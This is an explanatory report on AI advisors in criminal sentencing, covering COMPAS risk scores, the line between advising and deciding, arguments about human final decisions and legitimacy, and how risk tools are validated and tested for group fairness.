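# AI as advisor in criminal sentencing, and who is responsible for the sentence

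## Sentencing and the forms of AI advice

Criminal sentencing is the step after a conviction at which a court fixes the punishment. Whoever has the legal authority to fix it, usually a judge and sometimes a jury, is the sentencer. In many courts the sentencer now also has the output of a piece of software in the case file, most often a risk score: a number or category that estimates how likely the defendant is to offend again. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, list 27 US states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more in which at least one county uses or permits it. (The count is rough, since much of the list rests on sources from 2015 or earlier.)

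The usual description of these tools is that the software advises the judge, who then decides. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, also describes a human making the final decision in practice, with or without the tool. But nobody can tell from the rules how much of the deciding the human still does after receiving the advice. That depends partly on the kind of advice and partly on what the sentencer was trying to work out.

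### From conviction to sentence

The legislature sets the outer limits. In England and Wales, the maximum sentence for burglary of a home is 14 years in the Crown Court, according to the Sentencing Council, which writes the sentencing guidelines there. The guideline range is narrower, from a community order (a sentence served outside prison, under conditions) to six years in custody. Judges must follow the guideline unless doing so would not be in the interests of justice, the New Law Journal reported. Under the *Domestic burglary* guideline, the court first categorises the offence by harm and culpability, then adjusts that category's starting point up or down for the features of the case. If the offender depends on drugs and has a good enough prospect of success in treatment, the court can also consider a community order with a drug rehabilitation requirement.

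Before the hearing, the judge normally gets a pre-sentence report, which a probation officer writes after interviewing the defendant and collecting the criminal record. In Michigan, according to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), the report covers the offender's strengths and weaknesses, behaviour patterns, readiness for change and the programmes available, and any sentence it recommends must fit the guidelines unless the officer has grounds to depart from them. Judges therefore had advice from probation officers well before they had it from software. In US federal cases, the statute as reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte requires that the defendant, the defence lawyer and the prosecutor have the report at least ten days before sentencing. The two sides then argue for the sentence they want, and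 the judge chooses the sentence and gives reasons. The federal code (GovInfo, 2011) requires specific reasons when the sentence falls outside the guideline range.

The US statute lists the purposes of a sentence, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington summarizes in *Sentencing Factors*. A sentence should be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to punish justly, deter crime, protect the public from the defendant, and provide training or treatment. Lawyers call these aims retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019), a student note on machine learning in sentencing, remarks that they only occasionally point in the same direction.

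The purposes of sentencing also differ in how much they depend on a forecast. Retribution depends on how bad the act was and how much the person is to blame for it, so estimates of future behaviour don't help. Incapacitation depends almost entirely on a forecast, because locking someone up prevents crimes only if that person would otherwise have committed some. Rehabilitation requires a forecast of whether a given treatment would change the person. Deterrence of the general public depends on how other people will respond to the sentence, and a judge can learn almost nothing about that from the defendant's own record.

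A risk score therefore bears directly on one of the four aims. Donohue goes further, arguing that the tools optimise only incapacitation and may pull judges towards it and away from the others. That seems right about the risk score but a little unfair to the better-known products, which also measure "needs" such as drug use or unstable housing so that a probation officer can plan treatment around them.

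Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the same point in notation. The machine's prediction is $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$, where $X$ is the facts the tool records, such as age and prior convictions. The judge's own prediction is $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for informative factors the tool doesn't record, such as remorse, and $\varepsilon$ for noise, such as fatigue or the defendant's manner in court. The sentence $D$ can reflect both predictions, but it also depends on considerations like retribution and deterrence that appear in neither, so even a perfect $\hat{Y}_M$ would not determine $D$.

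### Four settings

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, arranges courts on a scale from least to most reliant on algorithms:

1. No algorithmic information. The human decides from the file and the hearing.
2. A prediction. The human also sees an estimate, such as "high risk".
3. A recommendation. The human also sees advice that names an action, such as "release without money bail".
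4. A rule that decides. The algorithm's output is the outcome.

In this report, an AI advisor is a system that gives a human sentencer a prediction or recommendation, which the sentencer may consider and is free to reject. An AI judge is a system whose output is itself the sentence. A right of appeal to a human doesn't turn an AI judge into an advisor, because the AI has already set the sentence being appealed.

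People tend to run predictions and recommendations together under the word "algorithm", and Albright's main point is that they shouldn't. Between the two sits a value judgment. Someone has to say which action goes with which level of risk, and the same predictions are compatible with many different answers. Kentucky gives a clean example. Its bail judges already had access to low, moderate and high risk levels. In June 2011 a new policy added advice on top: for low and moderate cases, don't set money bail. The calculation of risk stayed as it was. The policy could just as well have drawn the line under "low", and no statistic would have shown that to be an error. (The added advice did change what judges decided, on Albright's estimates.)

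Sentencing guidelines also belong on this scale, although few people think of them as AI. Donohue calls the US federal guidelines algorithms written by a committee, and the drafting history supports this description. One 1986 draft had users take the fourth root of the property damage on a calculator. While the guidelines were mandatory, a judge used tables to convert the facts of a case into a sentencing range whose top could exceed its bottom by no more than 25%. The guidelines were then very nearly a rule that decides the sentence. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made them advisory, which moved them to the recommendation setting without any change to the tables. A system's place on the scale therefore depends partly on the law around it, which inspecting the software would not reveal.

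### Building a risk score

The best-known risk tool is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed in 1998. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains how its score for violent reoffending works, and the method is more conventional than the tool's reputation suggests.

First an officer records facts, some from official files and some from an interview. The software condenses them into five quantities: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance (failures under earlier supervision, for instance). It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

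$$S = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{violence} + w_4\,\text{work/education} + w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

The weights reflect how strongly each quantity was associated with later violent offences in the company's study data. The guide shows the form of the sum but prints every weight as "w", without giving its value.

Because the total $S$ is not meaningful by itself, the software ranks it against the totals of a "norm group" of offenders and reports a decile from 1 to 10. In a reference sample of 7,381 offenders, totals ranged from about −4.1 to 1.9. With the combined norm group, totals up to −2.0 fall in deciles 1 to 4, which the tool labels low; totals above −2.0 and up to −1.2 fall in deciles 5 to 7, labeled medium; and higher totals fall in deciles 8 to 10, labeled high. The agency chooses the norm group, and a different choice can put the same total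 in a different decile.

A decile is a rank that is easy to misread as a probability. Decile 8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of reoffending. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) studied COMPAS on probation cases and found rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low band, 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band. Even in decile 10, the rate was 64.1%. The definition of reoffending also varies by tool. The original COMPAS scale for general reoffending predicted a new offence within two years, Michigan's version predicts a felony arrest within three, and Virginia's separate tool for nonviolent offenders predicts a new felony *conviction* within three.

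The guide illustrates the weights with an invented man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 and whose record includes two arrests for assault, one for domestic violence and one for a weapons offence. His score puts him in decile 3. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, with everything else the same, he would be in decile 8. Giving age this much weight makes sense in a forecast, because violence declines with age. But many judges treat youth as a reason for less punishment, and in Stevenson and Doleac's Virginia data, young defendants received shorter sentences than older ones with the same risk score.

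The violence score leaves out the offence being sentenced, which for a retributive judge is the main fact in the case. According to the guide, the current offence adds little to a forecast of general violence once the defendant's history is included.

The literature is inconsistent about whether these tools are AI. Albright describes COMPAS as a black-box machine learning model, and Donohue also classes it as machine learning. But the published formula is a weighted sum, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct the tool suggest something close to an ordinary linear model. They conclude that most risk tools now in use are older statistical instruments of this type. They found only one deployed system that used more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. COMPAS is opaque mainly because a company keeps the details secret, rather than because the model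 is too complicated to understand.

Probation officers in Michigan have completed a COMPAS assessment alongside every pre-sentence report since February 2014. The corrections department's manual says that the results should shape the supervision plan but should not drive the choice between prison and a community sentence. In a Kalamazoo County pilot, officers wrote the assessed needs into the report. Both judges said that this information had not changed their sentences but had helped them choose better probation conditions. Their accounts match the department's intended use, but two judges' descriptions of their own behaviour are weak evidence about the assessment's influence.

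### Other kinds of advice

Statistics on similar cases are a second form. Donohue favours databases in which a judge can look up what colleagues did with comparable defendants, and why. If anything, such a database predicts what other judges would do, not what the defendant will do. A display of the whole spread of past sentences is close to the prediction setting, but putting the median in large type at the top makes it work much more like a recommendation. Either way, somebody has decided which cases count as similar.

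Some AI systems recommend a specific sentence, such as "probation" or "18 months". Courts in Malaysia and China have used such systems.

Large language models are harder to place on the scale because their output depends on what the user asks for. A summary of the case file officially contains no prediction or recommendation, but the same model will propose a term of years if a judge asks for one. It will also draft the reasons for a sentence, which requires assuming an outcome, so the draft amounts to a recommendation with a justification attached.

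The COMPAS risk score gives the same total for the same inputs every time, and there is a fixed list of inputs to check. An LLM has no such list and no sentencing formula. It returns free text, and rewording the question can change the answer. But it can also take into account facts that a standard form leaves out. The use of LLMs in sentencing is newer and far less documented. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review excludes document drafting and legal research tools, so nearly all its evidence concerns risk scores and shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

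### One burglary, four ways

Reed, an invented defendant, is 24. He broke into an empty house on a weekday afternoon and took a laptop and some jewellery. He has pleaded guilty. He was first arrested at 15, has two earlier convictions for theft, and uses heroin. A clinic has offered him a treatment place that opens in two weeks. In this example, the guideline category gives a starting point of one year in custody, with a range from a community order to two years in custody.

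Without an algorithm, the judge has the pre-sentence report and the two lawyers. The prosecutor points to Reed's record, and the defence lawyer points to the clinic. The judge has to form her own view of whether Reed will do it again, probably without putting a number on it, and then decide how much that risk matters compared with what he did to the people whose house it was.

Suppose the report also includes a prediction that Reed's risk of reoffending is high, in decile 8. The judge learns that people with records like Reed's reoffend more often than most offenders do, but she still has to choose between custody and the clinic. A high score can support custody, since Reed can't burgle houses from a cell. It can equally support the clinic. Under the Michigan manual, officers are to concentrate treatment on higher-risk offenders, because these offenders have the most room to change and because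 intensive programmes can make low-risk people worse.

If the system adds a recommendation, the line reads "14 months' custody". Somebody has chosen that sentence in advance for everyone in decile 8 with this kind of offence. The judge is still free to pass a community order, but doing so now means overriding the advice. If Reed burgles another house in the spring, a document will show that the judge rejected a recommendation of custody. Albright thinks recommendations influence judges largely because a mistake has milder consequences for a judge when it matched the advice. An LLM could put the judge in the same position more gently, by writing three fluent paragraphs on why custody is unavoidable. If a clerk had asked it why treatment was appropriate, it could have argued for that just as fluently.

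If the system works as a rule that decides, its output of 14 months is Reed's sentence. The judge, if there is one, confirms the facts entered into the system and reads out the result. The clinic place can affect the sentence only if the designers gave the system a field for it. Otherwise, Reed's lawyer can't raise it with anyone until the appeal.

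## Whether a human should make the final decision

Once the system's output was Reed's sentence, his lawyer had nobody to tell about the clinic. That looks like a strong reason to keep a human in charge. To see how strong, it helps to start from the opposite case. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues for AI judges in numbered premises, which run as follows with a little trimming:

1. A well-designed sentencing system would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
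2. There is a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So there is a moral reason to use the system.
4. Courts ought to use whichever method the balance of reasons favours.
5. So, if all else is equal, courts ought to let the system set the sentence.

Anyone who wants a human to decide can object in two ways. They can deny premise 1, perhaps because software can't handle mercy or unusual facts. Or they can deny that all else is equal, because a human decision has some value even when the machine would have reached the same sentence. Better software might one day answer the first objection, but it would never answer the second.

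The objection to letting an AI decide sentences may also apply when the AI only advises. If a human judge signs whatever the AI recommends, the court may lose the benefit of having a human make the final decision.

### Comparing the machine with actual judges

Premise 1 gets much of its support from how human judges behave. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* notes that some courts and judges punish more severely than others, and that a single judge may treat black men more harshly than white women. The post also mentions judges who get harsher when hungry, a well-known finding from parole hearings that critics dispute because the cases weren't heard in random order. A fixed formula at least doesn't vary from one courtroom or day to the next.

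Judges are also hard to audit. With access to the software, an auditor can run Reed's case again with only his ethnicity changed and see whether the sentence is different. Nobody can do this with a judge, who will remember the first hearing. As the Leiden post points out, the reasons judges give cover only what they consciously took into account. Thomsen adds that people tend to give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions. He would require the whole model to be public, a condition COMPAS doesn't meet because its weights are secret.

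The legal scholar Vincent Chiao concludes that a sentencing algorithm should be compared with the courts as they are now rather than with an ideal court. Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), who report his view in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, agree that an incremental improvement on the status quo can be worth having, but they respond that calling a change an improvement requires some idea of the goal.

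A program that gives every burglar five years is perfectly consistent. A program that learned from past sentences would also be consistent, but the Leiden post warns that it would repeat the biases of the judges who imposed them.

A court might hope to gain consistency while keeping the judge. Poama, in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, describes a proposal from Chiao and others in which software predicts the sentence that other judges would typically give in a similar case, and the judge adjusts her own sentence in response. Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let $J$ be the sentence a judge would choose alone, $M$ the machine's figure, and $\lambda$ the fraction of the distance she moves towards it. Her sentence is then

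$$D = (1-\lambda)J + \lambda M$$

Suppose one judge would give Reed 8 months and another would give 20, and the machine's figure is 14. If each judge moves halfway to the machine's figure, the sentences become 11 and 17 months, and the gap between them falls from 12 months to 6. If each moves the whole way, the gap disappears, but the judges' own views no longer affect the sentence. If each judge moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way, the gap is multiplied by $1-\lambda$, which is also the weight left on the judge's own view.

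Judges could escape this trade-off by varying $\lambda$, following the figure closely in ordinary burglaries and ignoring it in unusual ones. Whether they do so needs to be measured. Poama's own objection to the proposal is "epistemic free-riding", in which a judge uses her colleagues' thinking and adds none of her own. If most judges did that, the typical sentence would soon be an average of sentences copied from earlier averages.

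### What counts as a better sentence

*Punishment and Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by the philosopher Jesper Ryberg, describes a hypothetical new algorithm that seems very good at determining sentences. It's hard to say how anyone would know whether its sentences were good.

If a sentencing system is measured by its agreement with human judges, which is the obvious standard, it can't by definition improve on them. Suppose bias leads a judge to give Reed 14 months when she would otherwise have given him 10. If the system recommends 10, the comparison counts that as a four-month error. Thomsen has the same objection to training a system on past cases. He thinks courts already punish too much, so the system would at best reproduce their injustices a little more efficiently.

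Accurate forecasting is not enough either. It matters only for the part of a sentence that depends on a forecast. Even there, two equally accurate tools can make different mistakes. One may flag more people who would not have reoffended, while the other misses more people who do. Choosing between them requires deciding which mistake is worse.

Ryberg (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, holds that the standard for assessing sentencing algorithms has to come from theories of punishment, which aren't yet developed enough to supply it. Consequentialists, who justify punishment by its effects, mostly lack the evidence to say how many months a burglary calls for. Retributivists, who justify it by what the offender deserves, haven't worked out how to translate that into a specific sentence length.

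Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, has proposed a way round this, which Ryberg describes and responds to. Experts with different views of punishment would each give what they think is the best sentence in a range of cases, and the mean or median for each case would be the target. One algorithm is then preferable to another if its sentences are closer to the targets overall. Douglas thinks this rule of thumb is very likely to pick the better system, but he doesn't claim that the targets are the right sentences.

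Ryberg objects to averaging experts' recommendations because experts disagree about kinds of punishment as well as amounts, and prison can't be averaged with an alternative to prison. He also points out that if a consequentialist says one year and a retributivist says three, a two-year sentence is wrong on both theories. This second objection seems less damaging than he thinks, since a court that can't tell which expert is right may sensibly choose two years to avoid being off by two. His more serious objection is that in many cases the experts' theories don't yield a number to average.

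Thomsen accepts the disagreement and treats it as a problem of choosing under uncertainty. In his example, a court gives one theory a 45% chance of being true, a second 30% and a third 25%. They recommend 30, 180 and 135 days respectively. He takes the weighted average, about 101 days, on the simplifying assumption that every theory objects equally to each day of deviation. But on that assumption the average isn't the best choice. The expected error of a sentence $s$ is

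$$W(s) = \sum_i p_i\,|s - s_i|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each theory and $s_i$ its recommended sentence. This is smallest at the weighted median, 135 days, where it comes to about 61 days, against 64 for Thomsen's average. He also notes that many theories regard too much punishment as worse than too little. If each day too many counts as twice as bad as each day too few, the best choice drops to 30 days. The theories' probabilities and recommendations are the same in both calculations. The designers of an AI judge would have to settle that ratio in advance, for every defendant.

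Even if a human makes the final decision, somebody still has to say which sentences are better when judges with an AI advisor sentence differently from judges without one. A court doesn't need a theory of punishment to reject an absurd system or to check whether similar cases get similar sentences. Beyond that, premise 1 is unproven, and so is the claim that human judges come closer to the just sentence.

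### Mercy and unusual facts

A more familiar objection to premise 1 is that no program can anticipate every fact that might matter. Thomsen replies that most facts about a case, such as the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, don't matter, and that a theory of just sentencing specifies which ones do. When the relevant facts are hard to list, a human can tell the system whether mitigating circumstances are present. He expects any plausible AI judge to need a lot of this human input, and prosecutors would still choose the charge.

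The reply is a bigger concession than it appears. If the system has one box for mitigation, worth two months off, Reed's treatment place counts the same as a kind letter from an employer. If the judge can instead enter how much the place is worth, she is again deciding a good part of the sentence herself. Mercy is even harder to include, because it often means giving a lighter sentence than the rules call for, and a box for mercy would make it one of the rules.

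Van Grunsven (2026) raises a longer-term version of this worry in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*. She argues that AI in law disrupts law's ability to help people get better at moral perception, which she develops from the philosophy of Iris Murdoch and which is roughly the ability to see what is morally at stake in a situation. Such disruption could plausibly happen in sentencing. A lawyer can make a judge look at something that courts have usually ignored, such as a violent partner who pushed the defendant into the crime, and other judges may then start to look for it. A system with fixed fields can't take such a factor into account until somebody redesigns the form.

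These are objections to an AI judge. An AI advisor that has no record of the clinic does Reed no harm if the judge knows about the clinic and feels free to act on that knowledge.

### Condemnation and public control

Isaac Taylor's *Justice by Algorithm* (2023) argues that something could be lost even if a machine's sentences were as good as a judge's. He compares two hypothetical judges. Judge Judy works out each sentence herself, while Judge Joe always passes the sentence recommended by ProTRACTOR, a program that Taylor assumes is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate one.

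Taylor starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, because it expresses condemnation. Expressing condemnation is valuable partly because it shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously. Taylor thinks the act of sentencing can also express condemnation. For example, a judge who gives one burglar a longer sentence than another indicates that the first burglary was worse. But the sentence expresses Joe's condemnation only if it is Joe's decision. Anyone may ask Joe to defend his choice to rely on ProTRACTOR, but he can't answer for Reed's 14-month sentence in particular, because none of his own reasoning led to it.

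ProTRACTOR is an advisor because Joe is legally free to reject every recommendation. Taylor can therefore say that algorithms threaten condemnation "even in an advisory role".

He then asks who would need to be in control for a sentence to still express condemnation. Judges are the natural candidates, but he doubts that they can keep control, since the software may be too complex or too secret for them to understand, and they may trust it too much even when they understand it. Control by just any human isn't enough, because a software company's employees have no standing to condemn anyone on the community's behalf. Taylor settles on "meaningful public control", which requires that people acting for the political community control sentencing decisions and bear moral responsibility for them. These people could be judges, or officials at a public agency who design the algorithm.

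An AI judge could satisfy Taylor's principle if a public agency built it and officials understood and stood behind its rules, while a human judge who always defers to a private company's secret score could fail it. His argument therefore counts against private control and against systems whose rules nobody wrote, which include most machine learning systems, but it doesn't favour advisors over AI judges as such.

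Condemnation also may not depend on the judge's deliberation at all. By convicting Reed, the court has already declared publicly that he did wrong, and the length of his sentence shows how serious his offence is under the law. In England, a judge must sentence an adult convicted of murder to life imprisonment, and few people would say that this sentence fails to condemn. Taylor could answer that Parliament chose the sentence, and that Parliament is about as public an agent as there is. That's a fair answer, but it means that the condemnation comes from Parliament rather than the courtroom, and the designers of a public AI judge could give the same answer.

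Public control also creates the danger that worries Thomsen most. He argues that in some societies, politicians have won support by appealing to uninformed demands for harsher punishment, while judges have used their discretion to soften the results. An AI judge developed under that pressure would be at least as harsh as the present rules, and no human judge would be left to soften its sentences. So although he finds AI sentencing desirable in theory, he concludes that it "may well be the case that we ought not to try". An AI advisor developed under the same pressure would probably be harsh too, but a judge who was free to reject its advice could still give a lighter sentence.

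### Legitimacy and the judge's reasons

Simmons points out in *Big Data, Machine Judges, and the Legitimacy of the Criminal Justice System* that whether the public will accept a machine's decisions is a separate question from whether the machine is accurate or biased. A decision is legitimate in the empirical sense if people accept it, and in the normative sense if they have good reason to accept it. Van Wingerden and Plesničar use legitimacy as the ideal that Chiao's comparison lacked, and ask whether human or machine judges come closer to it.

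For now, people accept human judges more readily than AI. According to the Leiden post, many people prefer human judges despite their flaws, especially when a decision carries symbolic weight. But this preference may rest partly on a mistake. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports an argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they already understand how humans decide. Acceptance of an AI advisor could also rest on a mistake, if the public thinks the judge decides the sentence when she mostly doesn't.

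The normative case for having a human make the final decision begins with the difficulty of judging. Chakravarti, who studies juries, argued in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that jurors remember their responsibility by wrestling with doubt. A machine can quantify uncertainty, but jurors have to work out what kind it is, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence falls short. She is writing about guilt, and the length of a sentence doesn't have to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. But her point about responsibility also applies to sentencing. It applies even when AI only advises, because she warns that information from AI can feel like a relief from the hard part of the decision.

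Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants that an AI system might one day predict exactly what a good judge would decide. But the prediction would still come from correlations, for instance in the syntax of legal texts, so the sentence could be right and its rationale deficient. Afrouzi regards this as a limit on AI judges however advanced they become. The argument is strong against systems that learn from past judgments, but much weaker against the system Thomsen wants, which would calculate sentences from an explicit theory of punishment instead of predicting what judges would decide.

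An AI advisor can avoid the objection entirely if the judge gives her own reasons for the sentence. If she adopts the AI's recommendation without reasons of her own, the sentence is as deficient as it would have been if the AI had decided alone.

### A working test

Whether an AI is an advisor or a judge therefore depends on what the sentencer does with its advice, so a law that requires a human signature isn't enough to make it an advisor. Taylor describes control as having both the power and the willingness to make one's own decision. A court can check for both with three questions.

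A sentencer can face a penalty for departing from the advice even without being reprimanded. If a court requires written reasons only for departures, agreeing is quicker. Many American judges also face elections, and an opponent can use a rejected recommendation of custody in an effective campaign advert if the defendant offends again. Requiring reasons whether or not the judge follows the advice would at least remove the difference in paperwork.

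A human sentencer needs enough information and time to disagree with the AI's advice. Taylor borrows this point from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a commander's veto is of little use if the commander lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to use it. A judge needs to know what a score measures and which facts went into it, and she needs another source for the facts. If she reads only an LLM's summary of the file, the software has already selected the material she might have used to disagree with it.

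One way to check whether the sentencer gives reasons of her own is to delete the recommendation from the judgment and see whether what remains still supports the sentence. If the only reason given is "The system recommended 14 months", nothing remains. An explanation that weighs the break-in and Reed's two earlier convictions against his chances at the clinic can support the sentence without the recommendation, but the reasons are not the judge's own if an LLM wrote them and she only signed. This is the easiest of the three to fake, even unintentionally, because a judge who has already seen the figure of 14 months can usually find respectable reasons for it.

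How often judges follow the advice doesn't answer these questions well, because Judy might agree with ProTRACTOR nearly every time after doing all the work herself. It's more useful to check whether judges notice when the advice is plainly bad. John Zerilli's chapter *Algorithmic sentencing* gives some reason not to assume the worst. It reports that findings about people and automation, though robust in other fields, don't seem to apply neatly to sentencing judges, whose incentives and ideologies appear to upset the usual pattern. That may mean that judges resist bad advice, or that they follow it when it suits them.

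If the answer to any of the three questions is no, the court has something close to an AI judge in that case, regardless of the statute. The answers can also differ between hearings. For Reed's judge, all three might be yes when she has the full report and an hour to think, but not when she has thirty cases to hear that day.

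## Testing an advisor before a court uses it

A judge who hears thirty cases in a day can't check the advice in each one. Somebody has to test the advisor on other cases beforehand and tell her how often it is wrong. A tester can do this for a risk score, which is a forecast, by waiting to see whether it comes true. A proposed sentence makes no prediction that can be checked this way. If Reed serves 14 months and never burgles another house, that doesn't show that 14 months was the right sentence.

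### Counting reoffending

Most studies of risk tools count rearrests or new convictions as a stand-in for reoffending, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that many crimes never enter the records. The count also depends on policing. If a city doubles its patrols in one district, people on probation there will look more dangerous even if their behaviour hasn't changed. Counting only convictions removes some mistaken arrests but misses even more crimes.

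For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court or to comply with parole conditions. Failure to appear matters a great deal for bail, but a judge sentencing a burglar mostly wants to know how likely the burglar is to commit another burglary.

Some outcomes are also missing, because nobody can observe what a man sent to prison for two years would have done outside in that time. In their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that prisoners would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. But judges may have released those people because of something the tool doesn't record, such as a place at a clinic, in which case the two groups aren't alike.

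### Ranking and calibration

The percentage of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a risk tool. If fewer than 5% of a group reoffend, a program that answers "no" for everybody is right more than 95% of the time and tells the judge nothing. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one person who reoffended and one who didn't. The AUC is the chance that the tool gave the first person the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

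$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

Here $S_1$ is the score of the person who reoffended and $S_0$ is the score of the one who didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take their figures from earlier reviews. For nine tools used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies of more than 500 people, the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75, so both extremes came from smaller studies. Six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. An older analysis of 68 studies in 13 countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. Given one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, a tool with an AUC of 0.66 ranks the reoffender as lower risk about one time in three. That is clearly better than chance, but it's a weak basis for adding months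 to a particular person's sentence.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool whose estimates were all twice as high as they should be would have the same AUC as a correct one. To catch that error, a tester has to check calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% risk will go on to reoffend. Very few validation studies report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, yet it is probably what a sentencing judge needs most, because she is deciding about one defendant rather than ranking a group.

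COMPAS reports risk in deciles, so a tester can check its calibration only after attaching a reoffending rate to each decile. New York's figures roughly do this for people on probation there by giving a rearrest rate for each of the three risk bands.

### What "high risk" means for one defendant

Judges often see a category rather than a number, which means someone has chosen a cut-off. In an illustrative group of 1,000 defendants, 200 would reoffend, and a tool is right about 65% of those who would and 65% of those who would not.

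| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 280 | 520 | 800 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 410 people, of whom 130 (32%) would reoffend. The other 280 are false positives. A judge who reads "high risk" as "will probably do it again" is wrong about two in three flagged defendants. The flag is still informative, because only 12% of the people without one would reoffend. But the tool classifies 650 people correctly, fewer than the 800 that the program that always answers "no" would get right.

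These error rates aren't unusually bad. If the flag is the only score, its AUC is 0.65, near the middle of the range for the larger sentencing studies.

The 32% depends heavily on how common reoffending is. Let $b$ be the base rate, meaning the share of all defendants who would reoffend. Let $t$ be the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and $f$ the share of everyone else whom it flags. The share of flagged people who would reoffend is then

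$$v = \frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

With $t = 0.65$, $f = 0.35$ and a base rate of 5%, $v$ falls to about 9%. The tool tells people apart as well as it did before, but there are many more people it can wrongly flag. Serious violence is much rarer than rearrest for any offence, so a flag is likely to be wrong most often about the crimes judges most want to prevent.

A higher threshold would reduce the 280 false positives but add to the 70 reoffenders whom the tool misses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter. This choice is easy to overlook because the supplier has usually made it before the court sees the product.

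### Error rates by group

A tool can have acceptable error rates overall and still treat one group of defendants worse than another. Testing for this requires a definition of equal treatment, and two reasonable definitions conflict. Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in every group. Equalized odds requires the tool to miss the same share of people who would reoffend in every group, and to wrongly flag the same share of people who would not.

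Suppose a second group of 1,000 defendants has a base rate of 10%. If the tool has the same error rates as it did for the 1,000 defendants above, it flags 65 of the 100 who would reoffend and 315 of the 900 who would not. Only 17% of flagged people in the second group would reoffend, compared with 32% in the first. A judge who gives the flag the same weight in both groups is too hard on the second.

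The designers could fix that by adjusting the tool until 32% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. If it still catches 65 reoffenders in the second group, it can flag only 205 people there, including 140 non-reoffenders, or 16% of the non-reoffenders in that group. In the first group the figure is still 35%, so a non-reoffender there is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk.

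Rearranging the formula for $v$ shows why no cleverer adjustment will help:

$$f = t \cdot \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v}$$

If two groups have the same $t$ and the same $v$ but different base rates, they must have different values of $f$, unless the tool flags no one wrongly. In practice, courts deal with groups whose base rates differ, and they use tools that flag some people wrongly.

The published evidence mostly concerns the first definition. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools found that predictive validity was broadly similar across racial and ethnic groups, although three of the studies reported worse results for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that this reassuring result rests on predictive parity, and that using equalized odds instead might have led to a different assessment.

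The base rates are also open to dispute because they usually come from arrests. If the police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, a tool could satisfy predictive parity for rearrest and still overestimate how much crime that group commits. Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve this, partly because age remains an input and black defendants in US data tend to be younger. Removing sex can do harm, because women reoffend less than men with similar records and a tool that ignores sex may overestimate their risk.

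A court can't have both kinds of equality, but it can ask the supplier for both sets of figures and say publicly which set it has chosen to equalize.

### Local trials and comparison with judges

Results from elsewhere are only a starting point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence isn't solid enough to say which tools are most reliable, or how a tool would perform outside the place where researchers studied it. Base rates explain part of the difficulty. A county that mostly sentences first-time offenders could buy a tool with an excellent record in a big city and find that its flags are usually wrong in that county.

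Before relying on the tool, a court can run it on its own cases for a while and hide the scores from the judges. Otherwise, the scores might influence who goes to prison, and therefore whose later behaviour can be observed.

A silent trial would also help show whether the tool forecasts better than the judge does unaided, which the AUC doesn't measure. Research on this is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime (mostly failure to appear) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. But Kleinberg's team built that algorithm for research. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before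 trial, and found that it produced more false positives for reoffending than judges deciding alone.

Both studies concern bail, where the law requires little from judges besides a forecast. A sentence also reflects retribution, so it doesn't show whether the judge's forecast was better than the tool's.

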